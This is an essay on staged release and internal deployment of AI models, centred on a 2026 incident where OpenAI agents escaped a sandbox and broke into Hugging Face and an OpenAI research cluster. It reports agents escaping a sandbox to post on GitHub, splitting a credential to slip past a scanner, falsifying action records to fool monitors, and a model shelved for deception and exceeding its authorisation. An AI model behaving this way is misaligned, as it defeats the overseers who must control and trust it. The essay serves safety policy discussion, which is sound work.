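In July, OpenAI tested a model that had fewer safeguards than the products it was selling, although staged release usually assumes that a model is safest before the public has it. OpenAI had a good reason, since a test with every safeguard on would partly measure the safeguards. But with fewer safeguards, something else has to contain the model, and OpenAI relied heavily on a sandbox that turned out to have security holes.

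After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. It found that the instructions and software surrounding a model in ChatGPT can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Both findings suggest that the products customers use are much less likely to behave this way. But the findings are OpenAI's own, and catching an attack that has already been studied is easier than catching a new one. A monitor that relies on records of an agent's actions can also miss what the agent hides. METR reports that agents researched how to falsify these records, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

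OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This could have made a difference on 27 June, when on-call staff relied on their own judgment in deciding to continue.

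### What a small trial can find

OpenAI also used a different method successfully in 2026. Before releasing a model that could work by itself for very long periods, it gave a limited group inside the company access and monitored what happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes faults found this way that the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming challenge only on the company's internal Slack. The challenge's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which the model's sandbox blocked. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into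 two pieces that the scanner did not recognise.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, rather than each action alone, and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

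This is good evidence for iterative deployment, because OpenAI learned something from use and then held back. However, it published no failure rates, and it judged for itself that everything the new monitor missed was low severity. One of those misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every program on the machine that the model had permission to stop.

Even this small trial affected people outside OpenAI. The company quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other entrants had already copied the technique, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The copying did no harm, but OpenAI could not have undone it even if it had been harmful.

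OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It had been monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the hacking evaluations. What a company learns from one kind of internal use protects people only if the company applies it to the other kinds.

### A thousand clean trials

A small trial is good at finding common faults but can easily miss a rare one that will appear many times once millions of people use the model.

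Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show this. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

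| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 trials find nothing | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

Widening access in stages reduces the problem. If each stage has ten times as many uses as the clean trials before it, the bound allows about 30 failures in the next stage (3/*n* × 10*n*). Going straight from 1,000 trials to a million uses allows 3,000. A developer that monitors each stage and stops when something goes wrong can therefore find a rare fault with much less harm. This is adequate when 30 failures would be tolerable, as with mistaken refunds, but not when a single failure could start a pandemic.

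The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble later use. The Hugging Face agents were not independent. They shared discoveries and reached milestones that METR says they could not have reached alone. Testing agents one at a time, even a thousand times, would reveal little about how a thousand agents behave when they can communicate. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident had used extremely high reasoning effort, so shorter trials might not have revealed the problem. Agents that think about how a test will score them may also behave differently when they do not expect a score.

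### The first users are inside the company

The internal trial and the hacking evaluation both happened before any outside partner had the model involved. It therefore makes sense to treat internal deployment, a developer's use of its own unreleased model, as the first stage of distribution. Few people may be involved, but they can run many agents close to the company's most sensitive computers. After Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

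A developer can also use a new model to help build the next one. If the new model has an unnoticed fault, it could introduce errors into its successor, or speed up the work so much that people cannot check it properly. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, is meant to limit these risks. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

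According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. There is some reason to prefer the 60 to 90 days he wants for the whole industry. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At OpenAI, 69 days passed between the first note on the message board and the company tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its agents. That situation was different and happened partly during training, but it shows how slowly a company may understand behaviour its staff have already seen. A delay of any length helps only if people use it to examine the model.

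### Letting outsiders test first

Many outside evaluators get little time with a model and see only its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access.

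| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask the model questions and read its answers, with minimal background information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine the model fully and retrain it, with comprehensive information | A major advance, or a release decision that depends on the results |

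Giving evaluators deeper access to a model reduces false negatives, in which they miss a dangerous ability. It also gives more people a chance to leak or misuse the model, though Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with measures such as temporary accounts and supervised access. Like developers, evaluators can run only a limited number of long tasks in a week.

Testing before release might not have covered the main Hugging Face model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before internal use as well. Kokotajlo proposes giving outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use, which would also cover unreleased models, though usually after staff had started using them.

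The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows the value and the limits of voluntary access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, although it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate, which left out the May training incidents and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

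METR worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It admits that this concern affected some judgments in drafting the report, but it stands by its findings. METR has also called for fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedy will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months.

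### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also find this kind of fault in its own tests and withhold the model from the public. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 and had promised a major improvement in working without human help.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was less inclined than before to avoid work but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Better vetting of users would not have fixed either problem, because honest customers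 rely on an agent's own reports to notice when it has gone too far.

OpenAI gave no new release date. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in a document of 18 November, OpenAI described the decision as a delay to give it more time to meet its safety criteria. The company had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, the day before, but that release does not by itself show that OpenAI has solved the problems it found in 6.1.

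Exame also reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios their next models are more capable than anything on sale but harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never be released to the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove its risks.
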